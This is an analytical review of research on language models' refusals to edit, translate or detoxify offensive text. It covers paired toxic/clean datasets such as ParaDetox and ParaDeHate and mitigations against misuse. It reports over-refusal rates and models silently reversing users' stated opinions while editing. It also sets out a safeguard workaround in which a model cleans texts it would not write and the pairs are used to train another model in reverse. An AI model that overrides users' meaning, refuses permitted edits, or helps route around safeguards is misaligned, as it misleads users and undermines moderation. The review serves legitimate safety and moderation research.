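The choice of models is a more serious limitation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini are several generations old and most of the others are small. Using a single instruction is another limitation, since different wording might have produced fewer refusals. El Attar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.32 when they listed the words to remove instead of asking it to detoxify the text. They think the list made the task clearer. It may also have made the model less likely to refuse, but the scores don't show whether the model refused or edited badly.

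Im and colleagues suggest having the model edit the text in another language and translate the result back. This reduced refusals in their test, but they recommend using it with caution.

### Improving and drafting opinion posts

Newer models seem to refuse much less often, at least when most of the posts are not hateful. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models work on social media posts about contested subjects to study whether the models change people's opinions while editing. They recorded refusals only so that they could exclude them from the analysis.

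In one task, the models improved existing tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the other, they drafted a post from a one-sentence argument on subjects such as gun control and school uniforms. The researchers worded each task in three ways and collected five replies to each wording.

| Model | Refused to improve a tweet | Refused to draft a post |
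|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.89% | 1.11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.85% | 0.33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03% | 0.24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60% | 0.26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.45% | 0.86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32% | 0.09% |

Eight of the nine models refused to improve tweets more often than they refused to draft posts, which seems to be the opposite of what the Columbia team saw in GPT-4. But the two tasks differed in more than editing versus writing. The tweets and the arguments came from different collections that shared only one topic, abortion, and the tweets may have been more offensive. Tsirtsis and colleagues attribute the refusals to hateful or otherwise offensive material in the texts.

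The drafting task also always gave the models somebody's argument to start from, so it was not strictly a generation request, and one of its three wordings asked for a rewrite. A fair test would ask a model to improve an offensive tweet, to write a new post based on the same tweet, and to write a post on the same subject with no text supplied.

These rates are not comparable with those of Im and colleagues either. Most of the tweets were presumably inoffensive, so the refusal rate for the offensive ones must have been higher than the rates in the table. Tsirtsis and colleagues also counted refusals more narrowly. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, accepted any reply that could be a social media post, even a moralising one. And for models that don't reason before answering, the researchers wrote the first words of each reply ("Final post:"). This probably prevented some refusals, since a refusal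 usually begins in the first few words. It can't explain all the differences, though. The researchers told gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5.6 Luna and the two Qwen models to begin with those words instead of writing the words for them, and three of these four models still rarely refused.

These users also wanted the tweet made more polished or engaging, whereas a user who asks a model to detoxify a post wants the offence removed. A more engaging version of a hateful tweet could do more harm than the original, so models might have more reason to refuse these edits than to refuse to detoxify a post.

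### Silent changes of opinion

The models that rarely refused did not always do what the user wanted. Tsirtsis and colleagues told them to keep the user's meaning, then used classifiers to check whether each new post still took the same side. When Gemma 3 12B improved tweets that opposed feminism, the classifiers judged 61% of the results to be in favour of it. The reverse happened with 0.4% of the tweets that supported feminism. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%.

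Some of these changes may be classifier errors, since the classifiers were about 82% accurate on tweets about feminism. A classifier trained mostly on angry posts against feminism might also mislabel a polite one as supportive. But such errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 61% and 0.4%.

These edits resemble the unannounced substitutions that Kim and colleagues found in joke writing. For a user who wanted to keep their argument, a reversed opinion is worse than an open refusal, especially if they post it without reading it closely. The researchers' definition of refusal excludes all of these edits. Counting refusals alone would make OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b look less cooperative than Gemma 3 12B because it refused nearly nine times as often, but it reversed only 17% of the tweets against feminism.

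### Translating sensitive and harmful text

Maskey and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often refused to translate sensitive text, even though translation should be one of the safest edits to request. Translation adds nothing to the text, and OpenAI's exception explicitly covers it. The researchers gave the model various tasks on supplied text, some of which only sounded dangerous, and counted the refusals they considered mistaken.

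| Task | Mistaken refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text into Hindi | 18 of 49 | 36.7% |
| Judge whether its sentiment is positive or negative | 13 of 47 | 27.7% |
| List its keywords | 155 of 645 | 24.0% |
| Draft an email or note based on it | 12 of 186 | 6.5% |
| Label the parts of speech | 3 of 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle its words | 1 of 186 | 0.5% |

Maskey and colleagues classified another 59 drafting refusals as defensible, reasoning that a new email could repeat harmful material, and this lowers the rate for drafting. The translation sample is small, so the true rate could easily be 25% or 50%. Still, Llama 3.1 8B refused to improve only 0.56% of the tweets in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues. The same model's willingness to edit evidently varies widely with the text and the task.

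In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used an uncensored model to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, then asked nine models to do nine ordinary tasks with each text, such as translating, polishing and summarising it. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to check whether the results were harmful.

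On average, 51% of the translations were harmful, compared with 40% of the summaries and 32% of the polished texts. Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful translations 61% of the time and Qwen3 96%. A faithful translation of a harmful text is harmful too, so these figures mostly reflect how often the models did as the user asked.

Hateful texts led to harmful output less often than any other kind, in an average of 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for texts with graphic violence. But GPT-5.2 produced harmful output from hateful texts in an average of 1.4 tasks, compared with 0.2 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the low refusal rate that Tsirtsis and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Luna, and suggests that OpenAI's newer models are more likely to edit hateful text.

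This evidence is only suggestive, because a harmless output is not necessarily a refusal. The model may have softened the text while translating it, or the moderation tool, which was right only about 80% of the time, may have missed the harm. None of these newer studies measures how often a leading model refuses to detoxify hateful posts, so none directly updates the rates that Im and colleagues found.

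Unlike Maskey and colleagues, Chu and colleagues regard a faithful translation of harmful text as a failure, and cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They disagree partly because they used different kinds of text. Many of Maskey and colleagues' texts were harmless questions containing alarming words, whereas Chu and colleagues chose only texts that break OpenAI's usage policy. A translator might reasonably translate the harmless questions but refuse a bomb recipe.

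Hateful posts are a harder case, because a moderator may need an accurate translation of the same text that a propagandist wants to spread in another language. The professional code is written for translators who know something about the client, but a chat model usually has only the text and the request. Detoxification avoids most of this difficulty, because a successful edit leaves a propagandist nothing hateful to spread. The objection that Chu and colleagues raise to translation therefore does not apply to such an edit.

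## Paired offensive and inoffensive text and the risk of training in reverse

Software that suggests politer versions of abusive posts learns best from examples that pair an abusive post with a polite version. People rarely write both, so researchers have to make the pairs. Horvitz and colleagues at Columbia warned that someone could train a model on such pairs in reverse to write offensive jokes.

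Researchers have good reasons to build such datasets. According to *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), a platform should ideally suggest the polite version to the user instead of forcing it on them. Researchers have also used English pairs to make language models' own writing less toxic.

### Paid workers and ParaDetox

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, published what they believe was the first parallel dataset for detoxification. They took 21,000 English sentences that a classifier had scored as toxic, a third each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled comments. Workers on a crowdsourcing website then did three tasks:

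1. **Paraphrase.** Rewrite the sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive but means the same, or mark it as impossible to rewrite.
2. **Check of meaning.** Compare the original with the new sentence and decide whether they mean the same.
3. **Check of toxicity.** Read the new sentence alone and decide whether it contains offence or swearing.

Workers earned money for a paraphrase only if it passed both checks, and for marking a sentence as impossible only if at least one other worker agreed. This discouraged careless rewriting and needless skipping. Several people did each check, and the team kept only answers it could be more than 90% confident in. The whole dataset cost $811.55.

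The result was 20,437 paraphrases of 12,610 sentences, so about 40% of the original sentences dropped out. Some of these were meaningless or not really toxic. The team deliberately left out others because they were offensive in content as well as wording, such as a claim that the contributors to a website are all racists. ParaDetox therefore contains mainly rude sentences that keep their meaning without the rudeness, and few whose whole point is an insult.

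The workers changed surprisingly little, making an average of 1.36 changes per sentence and reducing the average length from 12.1 words to 10.4. Some also corrected spelling and punctuation without being asked, or replaced neutral words such as "murder" with euphemisms.

To test the dataset, Logacheva and colleagues used it to train BART, a small language model, to detoxify text. The pairs clearly helped a great deal. Human assessors found that 76% of BART's edits were at once inoffensive, faithful to the original and fluent, compared with 37% and 15% for two earlier systems from *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021), which had learned without pairs, and 21% for simply deleting swear words.

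BART did nearly as well after training on 1,000 pairs as it did after training on the full set, scoring 0.62 and 0.68 on an automatic measure that multiplies scores for politeness, meaning and fluency. The measure is rough, though, since the workers' own paraphrases scored only 0.66.

### GPT-4o mini and ParaDeHate

In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave all three tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. (This is Shuzhou Yuan, who also worked on the refusal study by Im and colleagues, not the Yuan of OpenAI's paper on safe completions.) They chose GPT-4o mini over the larger GPT-4o because it refused less often in a trial, but the trial had only 20 sentences and the two models differed by only two refusals.

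Yuan and colleagues first had GPT-4o mini redo ParaDetox from the same toxic sentences, which gave 19,726 pairs, and trained a larger version of BART on each dataset. The BART trained on GPT-4o mini's pairs removed toxicity about as well as the one trained on the workers' pairs (98% of outputs against 96%) and wrote more fluently (91% against 71%). However, its edits were less similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.70 against 0.85 on a scale where an unchanged text scores 1. Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable, which is fair for removing toxicity, but GPT-4o mini seems to have rewritten the sentences more freely than the workers, who often changed only a word or two.

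The team then collected 11,905 posts that earlier researchers had labelled as hateful. GPT-4o mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, or 34%, but it rewrote 474 of those after the team reworded the request. The team dropped the other 3,629, reasoning that they might be meaningless or impossible to detoxify. This is plausible for some of them, since ParaDetox workers also gave up on many sentences, but a refusal is weak evidence that a post can't be detoxified. The remaining 8,276 posts, paired with their rewrites, make up ParaDeHate.

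The quality checks are the weakest part of the method because GPT-4o mini checked its own edits. The published numbers also include no separate count of rejected edits, since 11,905 posts minus 3,629 refusals is exactly 8,276. Either every edit passed both checks or the team counted the failures as refusals. The team tested the model's checks by comparing their results on the ParaDetox sentences with two automatic measures. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity. The paper reports no human check of the hate speech edits.

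Yuan and colleagues then trained BART on ParaDeHate and compared it with other ways of detoxifying the same kind of post.

| Version of the posts | Judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31% | 1.00 | 47% |
| Toxic words deleted | 65% | 0.96 | 39% |
| Edited by BART with no extra training | 32% | 0.97 | 49% |
| Edited by ParaGeDi, the better of the two 2021 systems | 95% | 0.72 | 62% |
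| Edited by BART trained on ParaDeHate | 95% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Edited by GPT-4o mini | 98% | 0.74 | 76% |

(The paper's text gives 78% instead of 71% for the fluency of the trained BART.)

Training on the pairs turned a model that mostly copied its input into a usable detoxifier. But in the first row, the classifier labelled nearly a third of the unedited hateful posts non-toxic, which is a reason to distrust the toxicity column. It probably also missed some of the hatred that survived editing. The advantage over ParaGeDi is also much smaller than the one Logacheva and colleagues found with human assessors.

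GPT-4o mini's work on ParaDeHate cost $3.39 in total, or about a hundredth as much per pair as ParaDetox.

### Other parallel datasets

Other teams have also replaced paid workers with models, and some ran into refusals. *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation*, an earlier project that produced a synthetic version of ParaDetox, found that safety training often kept models from detoxifying text. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, used nine openly released models to clean up toxic posts in four languages, then filtered out refusals and kept the best edits.

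Human-made pairs are scarce outside English. A 2024 competition covered nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Amharic, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). The competition's dataset, MultiParaDetox, has only 1,000 pairs per language.

| Dataset | Language | Pairs | Who wrote the inoffensive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | English | 20,437 | Paid workers |
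| MultiParaDetox | Nine languages | 1,000 per language | People |
| SynthDetoxM | German, French, Spanish, Russian | 4,000 per language | Nine open models |
| ParaDeHate | English | 8,276 | GPT-4o mini |

Moskovskiy and colleagues compared their synthetic pairs with the human-made ones in German, Spanish and Russian. They trained a model on the 400 public human-made pairs per language, and others on batches of 400 synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs produced better detoxifiers on average, at least by automatic measures. So a team with little money and no access to a commercial chat model can now make pairs that work about as well as human-written ones.

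In all these datasets, people wrote the toxic half, and another person or a program rewrote it to be non-toxic. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a test set called ParaTox, for which a language model wrote both a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence.

### The argument for reverse training

The warning in the Columbia paper takes up three sentences of its ethics statement. Horvitz and colleagues feared that malicious users could "circumvent existing safeguards" by having a model edit offensive texts it would not have written, and then train another model on the results. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

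1. Offensive jokes are easy to find.
2. A model that declines to write such jokes will still clean them up.
3. A joke and its cleaned-up version form a pair, which someone can use in either direction.
4. A model trained to go from the clean version to the offensive one would write offensive jokes.

This is a reason to worry about editing jokes only if the trained model would give a malicious user something they could not easily get another way. The researchers do not state this additional premise.

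Offensive jokes are easy to find. *CleanComedy* (Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues, 2024) lists public joke collections for researchers, including one with 92,153 jokes sorted into clean, dark and dirty. The team merged several collections and had people rate a sample of 100 English jokes. The raters marked about 26% as toxic or inappropriate, and the share was still 11% after the team had applied several filters to the collection.

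### Whether models supply the clean half

The claim that models will clean up offensive text is mostly true. Besides the Columbia team's experience with GPT-4, *DESTEIN* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to write non-toxic counterparts to toxic samples in order to make other models less toxic. But in ParaDeHate, GPT-4o mini never produced clean versions of 30% of the hateful posts.

Those refusals probably did little for safety. The model likely refused the most hateful posts, which would make a dataset of its edits somewhat milder than the posts it came from. Someone who wanted pairs for a bad purpose would still have the other 8,276, and a moderator with one of the refused posts would have no clean version of it.

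It is also unclear how much the detour through cleaning was needed. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT make small edits in both directions to produce training pairs for hate speech detectors. It returned something other than a stock refusal or a copy of the input for 6,409 of 6,503 hateful texts it was asked to make harmless, and for 5,679 of 5,759 harmless texts it was asked to make hateful, or about 98.6% in each case.

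These figures are weak evidence against an asymmetry. When two of the researchers read a sample of ChatGPT's hate speech edits, they found that 42% had failed to change the text from hateful to harmless or the reverse. They do not report the failures by direction, so ChatGPT may often have answered a request for hateful text with something inoffensive. They do report that, given the same instructions, it sometimes wrote the hateful version and sometimes declined. Its safeguard against adding hatred was therefore unreliable in 2023, and a person could get at least some hateful versions just by asking.

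OpenAI's models have since become stricter. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier test in which researchers asked models for hateful text. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful samples out of 1,836 in the original test and none in the repeat. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS also produced none. The stricter a model is about writing, the more a malicious user might gain by asking it only to edit. But one of the newer models in the test, Mistral-Instruct, did write hateful text, so a user refused by one model could try another.

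### Whether pairs work equally well in both directions

Nothing in a file of pairs fixes which text is the input. If *x* is the offensive text and *y* the clean one, a detoxifier learns

*P*(*y* | *x*)

which is the probability of each possible clean version given the offensive text. A model trained in reverse would learn *P*(*x* | *y*) from the same file. Horvitz and colleagues are right about this, and Logacheva and colleagues concede it about their own dataset, which they say "can indeed be used in the reverse direction".

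A model trained in reverse would not necessarily work well, however. An offensive sentence usually has a few obvious clean versions and contains everything needed to write them, whereas a clean sentence has countless offensive versions and nothing in it indicates which one to choose. Unfunning makes this worse, because someone who reads "Accountants ask for a transfer" can't tell that the original joke was about houseplants. A model trained on such pairs would have to invent the joke, and each pair would show it only one joke that someone else invented.

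The best evidence for the warning is that people have already used humour pairs to write humour. Horvitz and colleagues mention an earlier project that used headlines from the Unfun game to generate new satire, and they hope their own data will improve both the detection and the generation of humour. If pairs can help a model write harmless satire, it is reasonable to worry that they could also help a model write offensive jokes.

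But they do not say how good the satire was. Their own experiment included a small-scale use of pairs in reverse, since GPT-4 saw serious headlines turned into funny ones before it wrote its own, and the results were poor. (Examples in a request are a much weaker form of teaching than training, so this does not settle the matter.)

Vikhorev and colleagues trained a model on jokes, but without pairs of offensive and inoffensive text. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it on tens of thousands of jokes from their filtered collections. Raters gave its English jokes 2.11 out of 5, compared with 2.65 for Meta's publicly available chat version and 3.02 for GPT-4o. They also marked 13% of its jokes as toxic or inappropriate, compared with 4% for the chat version, even though the team had tried hard to remove offensive jokes from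 the training data.

No published study seems to have trained a model on reversed pairs and then measured how offensive or funny its jokes were. The idea that such training would produce a working joke writer is therefore still a conjecture, though a plausible one.

### The ParaDetox team's reply

Logacheva and colleagues doubt that a model trained on ParaDetox in reverse would produce natural-sounding text, because of an effect known from translation. Translated texts differ in vocabulary and grammar from texts originally written in the same language, and a system trained with translations as its input does less well on ordinary text. The clean half of ParaDetox is a kind of translation from rude English into polite English. A model trained in reverse would learn from these slightly artificial sentences and might do badly when given a normal one. The researchers call this a hypothesis that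 needs testing.

The workers tended to correct spelling and punctuation, which supports the hypothesis because real posts are messier than the inoffensive half of the dataset. But they made fewer than one and a half changes per sentence, so most of each inoffensive sentence is an internet user's own words, and it is much closer to ordinary text than a translation from another language would be. The effect may be stronger in ParaDeHate, where GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts more thoroughly, but it may matter less for today's language models, which have seen far more varieties of English than the translation systems behind the original finding. On balance, the hypothesis seems a weak reason for reassurance.

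Their other reply is more convincing. They point out that anyone can make a neutral text offensive relatively well with a simple rule, such as inserting obscenities from a list. If a dataset only helps people do the same thing, it adds little risk.

This applies to rude posts, but not obviously to jokes. Adding a swear word to a sentence about accountants makes it ruder without making it a joke. If reverse training taught a model to write jokes that were both offensive and funny, it would give people something they couldn't get from a list of obscenities.

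The risk of training in reverse is most serious when someone wants many passable insults on a given subject and doesn't much care whether they are funny. Harassment may well be like this, since an insult can hurt its target whether or not anyone laughs. Someone who only wants crude abuse has little need of paired text, because cruder methods will do. Pairs might help a person who wants clever offensive jokes, but they are probably a poor way to teach cleverness.

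### What the clean half adds

By OpenAI's marginal-risk argument, the clean half matters only if it lets a user do something that the offensive jokes alone would not.

A model can become more offensive in general without training on pairs. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports that GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, became clearly more toxic after further training on toxic text alone. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes a similar training run, which its researchers used as a comparison while looking for ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Pairs could teach a model something that unpaired offensive text could not, which is how to turn a particular harmless sentence into an offensive one on the same subject. The ParaDetox results suggest that pairs are far better than unpaired text for teaching a model to make offensive sentences inoffensive. If pairs had the same advantage in reverse,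 they would give a malicious user more control over what the insults were about.

Even that may not need training. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested whether models could write the toxic half of a detoxification dataset. They used openly released models that no longer refused, and these rewrote thousands of neutral sentences in toxic language. Detoxifiers trained on these rewrites scored between 0.32 and 0.46 on a joint measure of politeness, meaning and fluency, compared with 0.48 for one trained on human-written sentences.

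Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety. The people whose posts are in ParaDetox used 390 different insults, while most of the models used fewer and repeated some of them heavily. One model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times. This partly supports the Columbia warning, because pairs based on real jokes would contain the variety that these models lacked. But the study also counts against the warning, because a malicious user with an open model could already get abusive versions of harmless sentences without any pairs, and may not mind if they are repetitive.

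Large collections of hateful text written by models also exist. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a method that has models write hate speech in the style of many imagined users to train detectors. The detectors trained this way do nearly as well as commercial language models and are much smaller.

Thousands of these pairs are already public. Anyone can download *ParaDetox* from the website Hugging Face, and Yuan and colleagues have released ParaDeHate, which consists of hate speech. A chat model's refusal would do little to stop someone from making more. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) cites a small English detoxifier that has been on Hugging Face since 2023, along with another synthetic multilingual dataset.

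Paying people to clean up offensive text is also affordable. Running 1,000 sentences through all three ParaDetox tasks cost about $41. If every chat model refused to do this work, the price of a dataset the size of ParaDeHate might rise from a few dollars to a few hundred. That could deter someone who was merely curious, but not a group planning a harassment campaign.

Pairs of offensive and inoffensive jokes are a partial exception. ParaDetox and ParaDeHate consist of posts, few of which are likely to be jokes, and the Unfun headlines are jokes but seldom very offensive. A large public set of offensive jokes with clean versions would be new, and the Columbia method would make it cheap to produce. The clean versions would add more here than they do for ordinary abuse, although it is uncertain whether a model could learn much from them.

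The clean text can itself be a problem. *Text Detoxification* (2025) warns that people could use detoxifiers to "obscure harmful intent" and get past moderation. A polite argument for excluding some group from public life may escape a filter that would have caught the same argument with slurs in it. This misuse seems a more immediate concern than training in reverse because it needs no dataset or additional training, only a model that keeps the meaning of a hateful post as instructed. The paper recommends having people supervise such systems.

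### Monitoring bulk use

A provider could look for accounts that send thousands of offensive texts for cleaning, but this would be difficult because the amounts involved are small. All of GPT-4o mini's work on ParaDeHate cost less than a cup of coffee in many cities, and BART needed only about 1,000 pairs to become a decent detoxifier. If the reverse task needed a similar number, a provider would have to set its threshold so low that it would also flag any forum that cleaned up its users' comments.

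A provider could make false alarms less disruptive for researchers and moderators by asking the customer for an explanation before blocking anything, or by letting research groups register in advance. Monitoring might then catch careless misuse of the provider's own models without too much disruption to legitimate work.

### Terms of use and licences

Providers and dataset owners can also put a written ban on reverse training. ParaDetox already has an OpenRAIL licence, a type that lets people use a work freely as long as they avoid a list of harmful uses. *Text Detoxification* reports following this licence. It also used a third dataset, which had no explicit licence, and voluntarily limited that use to academic research.

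Malicious users presumably ignore such terms, although honest researchers follow them. The terms are still worth having because they give a provider clear grounds to close an account and a website clear grounds to remove a model trained to write abuse.

How much legitimate research a ban would prevent depends heavily on its wording. If a provider banned all training on its models' outputs, it would also ban ParaDeHate, which is meant for training small detoxifiers that a forum could run cheaply. A ban on training models to add abuse would still allow that work. This narrower ban seems unlikely to prevent any legitimate moderation research apart from projects like that of Pletenev and colleagues, which an exception for research could cover.

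### Controlled access to datasets

A team could share its pairs only with people who apply and explain their purpose. This would be a real obstacle to casual misuse, but it is too late for ParaDetox, which has been public since 2022 and must have been copied many times.

MultiParaDetox gives an idea of how withholding pairs affects research. The organisers released only 400 of its 1,000 pairs per language and kept the other 600 to test competitors' systems. They were not trying to prevent misuse, but the effect on other researchers was much the same. Moskovskiy and colleagues complained that the public part was too small to train large multilingual models, so they made and released 4,000 synthetic pairs for each of their languages. Withholding the data slowed detoxification research a little and did not keep pairs scarce for long.

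Speakers of less widely used languages would lose the most. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) notes that African languages lack comparable datasets. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which concerns Tatar, concludes that successful detoxification in such languages depends mainly on good parallel data. English-speaking moderators could manage without another public dataset, but a team working on Yorùbá might have no other data to start from.

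Controlled access makes the most sense for material that is not yet public and that moderators can easily do without. Paired offensive and inoffensive jokes fit this description fairly well. A team that built such a set could share it with other humour researchers on request, and few forum moderators would notice that it was missing.

### Releasing classifiers instead of pairs

Many researchers want pairs only to train a classifier, so a team could keep the pairs private and release the classifier. This would have suited the Columbia project, which was about detecting humour, and would preserve much of the benefit for moderation. Sen and colleagues found that detectors of sexism and hate speech did better on unfamiliar datasets when their training data included human-edited pairs, and that ChatGPT's edits helped almost as much. They released their classifiers but also published the model-written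 edits.

However, this would not help anyone who wanted to build a detoxifier, because a classifier can only label posts. Outsiders would also find it harder to identify the classifier's flaws. Sen and colleagues read the automatic edits and found that many had failed, and they warn that training on pairs can teach a classifier to treat the mere mention of a minority as a sign of hatred. Other researchers could still detect that bias by testing the classifier on harmless posts, but without the pairs they could not easily trace its cause or correct it.

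A public classifier also carries some risk, because people can use it to check whether a disguised post will get through, but it reveals much less than the pairs do. For ordinary toxic posts, where thousands of pairs are already in circulation, withholding new ones would hinder moderation research more than it would hinder malicious users. For offensive jokes, releasing a classifier publicly and sharing the pairs on request would keep most of the benefit without making moderators' work much harder.

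## Why a model may refuse to write and agree to edit

The misuse that Horvitz and colleagues feared depends on models continuing to clean up jokes that they would not write. There are at least four possible explanations for this behaviour:

- **Policy.** The developer wants the model to treat the two requests differently.
- **Training data.** The model has learned to refuse requests of a certain form, such as "write a joke about".
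- **Output.** The developer's training or filters judge the reply, and a cleaned-up joke contains nothing to object to.
- **Toxic words.** The model reacts to toxic words in the request, whatever the task.

GPT-4 was also better at removing humour than at adding it, but a lack of skill produces a poor joke, not a refusal.

### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows what a model would do with a joke that demeans a protected group if only that explanation applied.

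| Request | Policy | Training data | Output | Toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new joke | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Usually agree |
| Translate the user's joke | Probably agree | Agree | Refuse | Refuse |
| Correct its grammar | Probably agree | Agree | Refuse | Refuse |
| Remove the offence | Agree | Agree | Agree | Refuse |
| Make it harsher | Refuse | Agree | Refuse | Refuse |

The policy column follows OpenAI's published rules, which are somewhat unclear about whether translating hateful text is allowed. The last column says "usually agree" for a new joke because a request for one doesn't have to contain any toxic words.

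The explanations based on policy, training data and output all predict what the Columbia team saw in GPT-4, so the team's remark counts only against the idea that toxic words alone cause refusals. If GPT-4 gave its refusals when the team asked it to make serious headlines funny, they also count against the training-data explanation, because those requests took the form of edits.

For the joke about dull accountants, OpenAI's rules allow all five requests, and the joke contains no word that would trigger a filter. If a model refused to write such a joke but agreed to edit one, it would probably be reacting to the form of the request.

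Unlike the other explanations, policy can affect a model only through training, instructions or filters. It may explain why a developer is content to leave the difference in place, but not how the model came to behave that way.

### Refusals learned from the form of a request

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help to create a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but a model trained to refuse this request may also learn to associate "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal, and then refuse other requests that contain those phrases. The researchers call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

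To test the idea, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in a safety-training dataset and keep the rest. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on the harmful originals, each paired with a refusal, it refused all of the harmless versions. When the researchers also trained it on ordinary requests with helpful answers, and gave those more weight, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for loose paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

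The choice of ordinary requests mattered a great deal. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model ended up refusing 96% of the problems in a set of school mathematics questions. With just 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones, it refused 1%. (It also complied with more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1% on one test.)

If most of a developer's refusal examples are requests for new text, a model could learn to associate "write a joke about" with refusing, but not "correct the grammar". Researchers have also found that safety training is weaker on tasks such as summarising and translating than on answering questions, as one would expect if the examples were mainly questions. But Xue and colleagues did not test editing, and OpenAI has not published the examples it used for GPT-4, so outsiders can't check how many were requests for new text.

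Maskey and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the task matters, because they used the same texts in different tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused 67 times when asked to continue a passage and 80 times when asked to reply in a conversation, but only eight times when asked to shuffle the letters. These counts include refusals that the team considered defensible. The model refused far more often when asked to write something new, but it also often refused to translate, so the difference is not simply between writing and editing.

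### Training on the safety of the reply

OpenAI switched from judging requests to judging replies in 2025 because the older method depended too much on how a request sounded, according to Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI. They gave o3, a model trained the older way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. It fully answered the neutral-sounding request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although a full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

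The new method, safe completion, has two stages. OpenAI first assigns each training request to a category, such as erotic content or privacy. Each category has a written specification of what a reply may contain, and the model learns from example answers written using that specification. It can answer in full, give only safe, general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. In the second stage, OpenAI trains the model on the reward described earlier, helpfulness multiplied by safety.

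This reward favours a clean version of a hateful joke, but whether it favours a faithful translation depends on the specification. If the specification includes OpenAI's exception for user-supplied text, the translation counts as safe and earns a high reward. If the specification covers only the words of the reply, the translation earns almost nothing, and the model earns more by toning the joke down. So judging the reply still requires a policy on what counts as safe.

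Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, some of them about hate speech. The model trained on safe completions gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear and was about as safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more useful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison on requests about illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe and 87% of the other model's. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's more helpful in 30%. The main comparisons did not separate editing from other requests.

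The request still matters under this method. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a way of making refusals more constructive, reports that other researchers have also moved towards judging the reply.

Safe completion came too late to explain how GPT-4 behaved in early 2024. However, people had scored GPT-4's replies during its training, and a rater would have had little reason to mark down a harmless sentence. Judging by output could therefore have influenced GPT-4 even without safe completion.

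It is also unclear how far the new method affects translation. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced harmful output from hateful texts more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo did. That would be surprising if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to avoid hateful output whatever its source. Perhaps OpenAI's specification makes an allowance for text the user supplies, or the training included few requests of this kind.

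### Filters on requests and replies

What a commercial filter blocks can depend on which text it checks. Microsoft runs classifiers on both the request and the reply for models on Azure AI Foundry, its service for developers. For some models, developers can adjust the request and reply filters separately. The classifiers rate the severity of hateful content as safe, low, medium or high. A slur quoted directly in a research paper or dictionary counts as low, language that mocks a group's attributes as medium, and propaganda that calls for violence against a group as high.

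A filter that blocks requests rated medium or above, as Google's filters do, would stop a user's joke about disabled people before the model could clean it up. A filter on the reply would let the clean version through but block a faithful translation. Filtering replies therefore gives the results in the table's output column, while filtering requests gives results close to those in the toxic-words column.

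Microsoft's low rating for quoted slurs shows that a filter can partly account for context. But Microsoft's description of that rating mentions research papers, dictionaries and media, not text a user wants to edit, so a joke pasted in to be cleaned up might not get a low rating.

### Toxic words in the user's text

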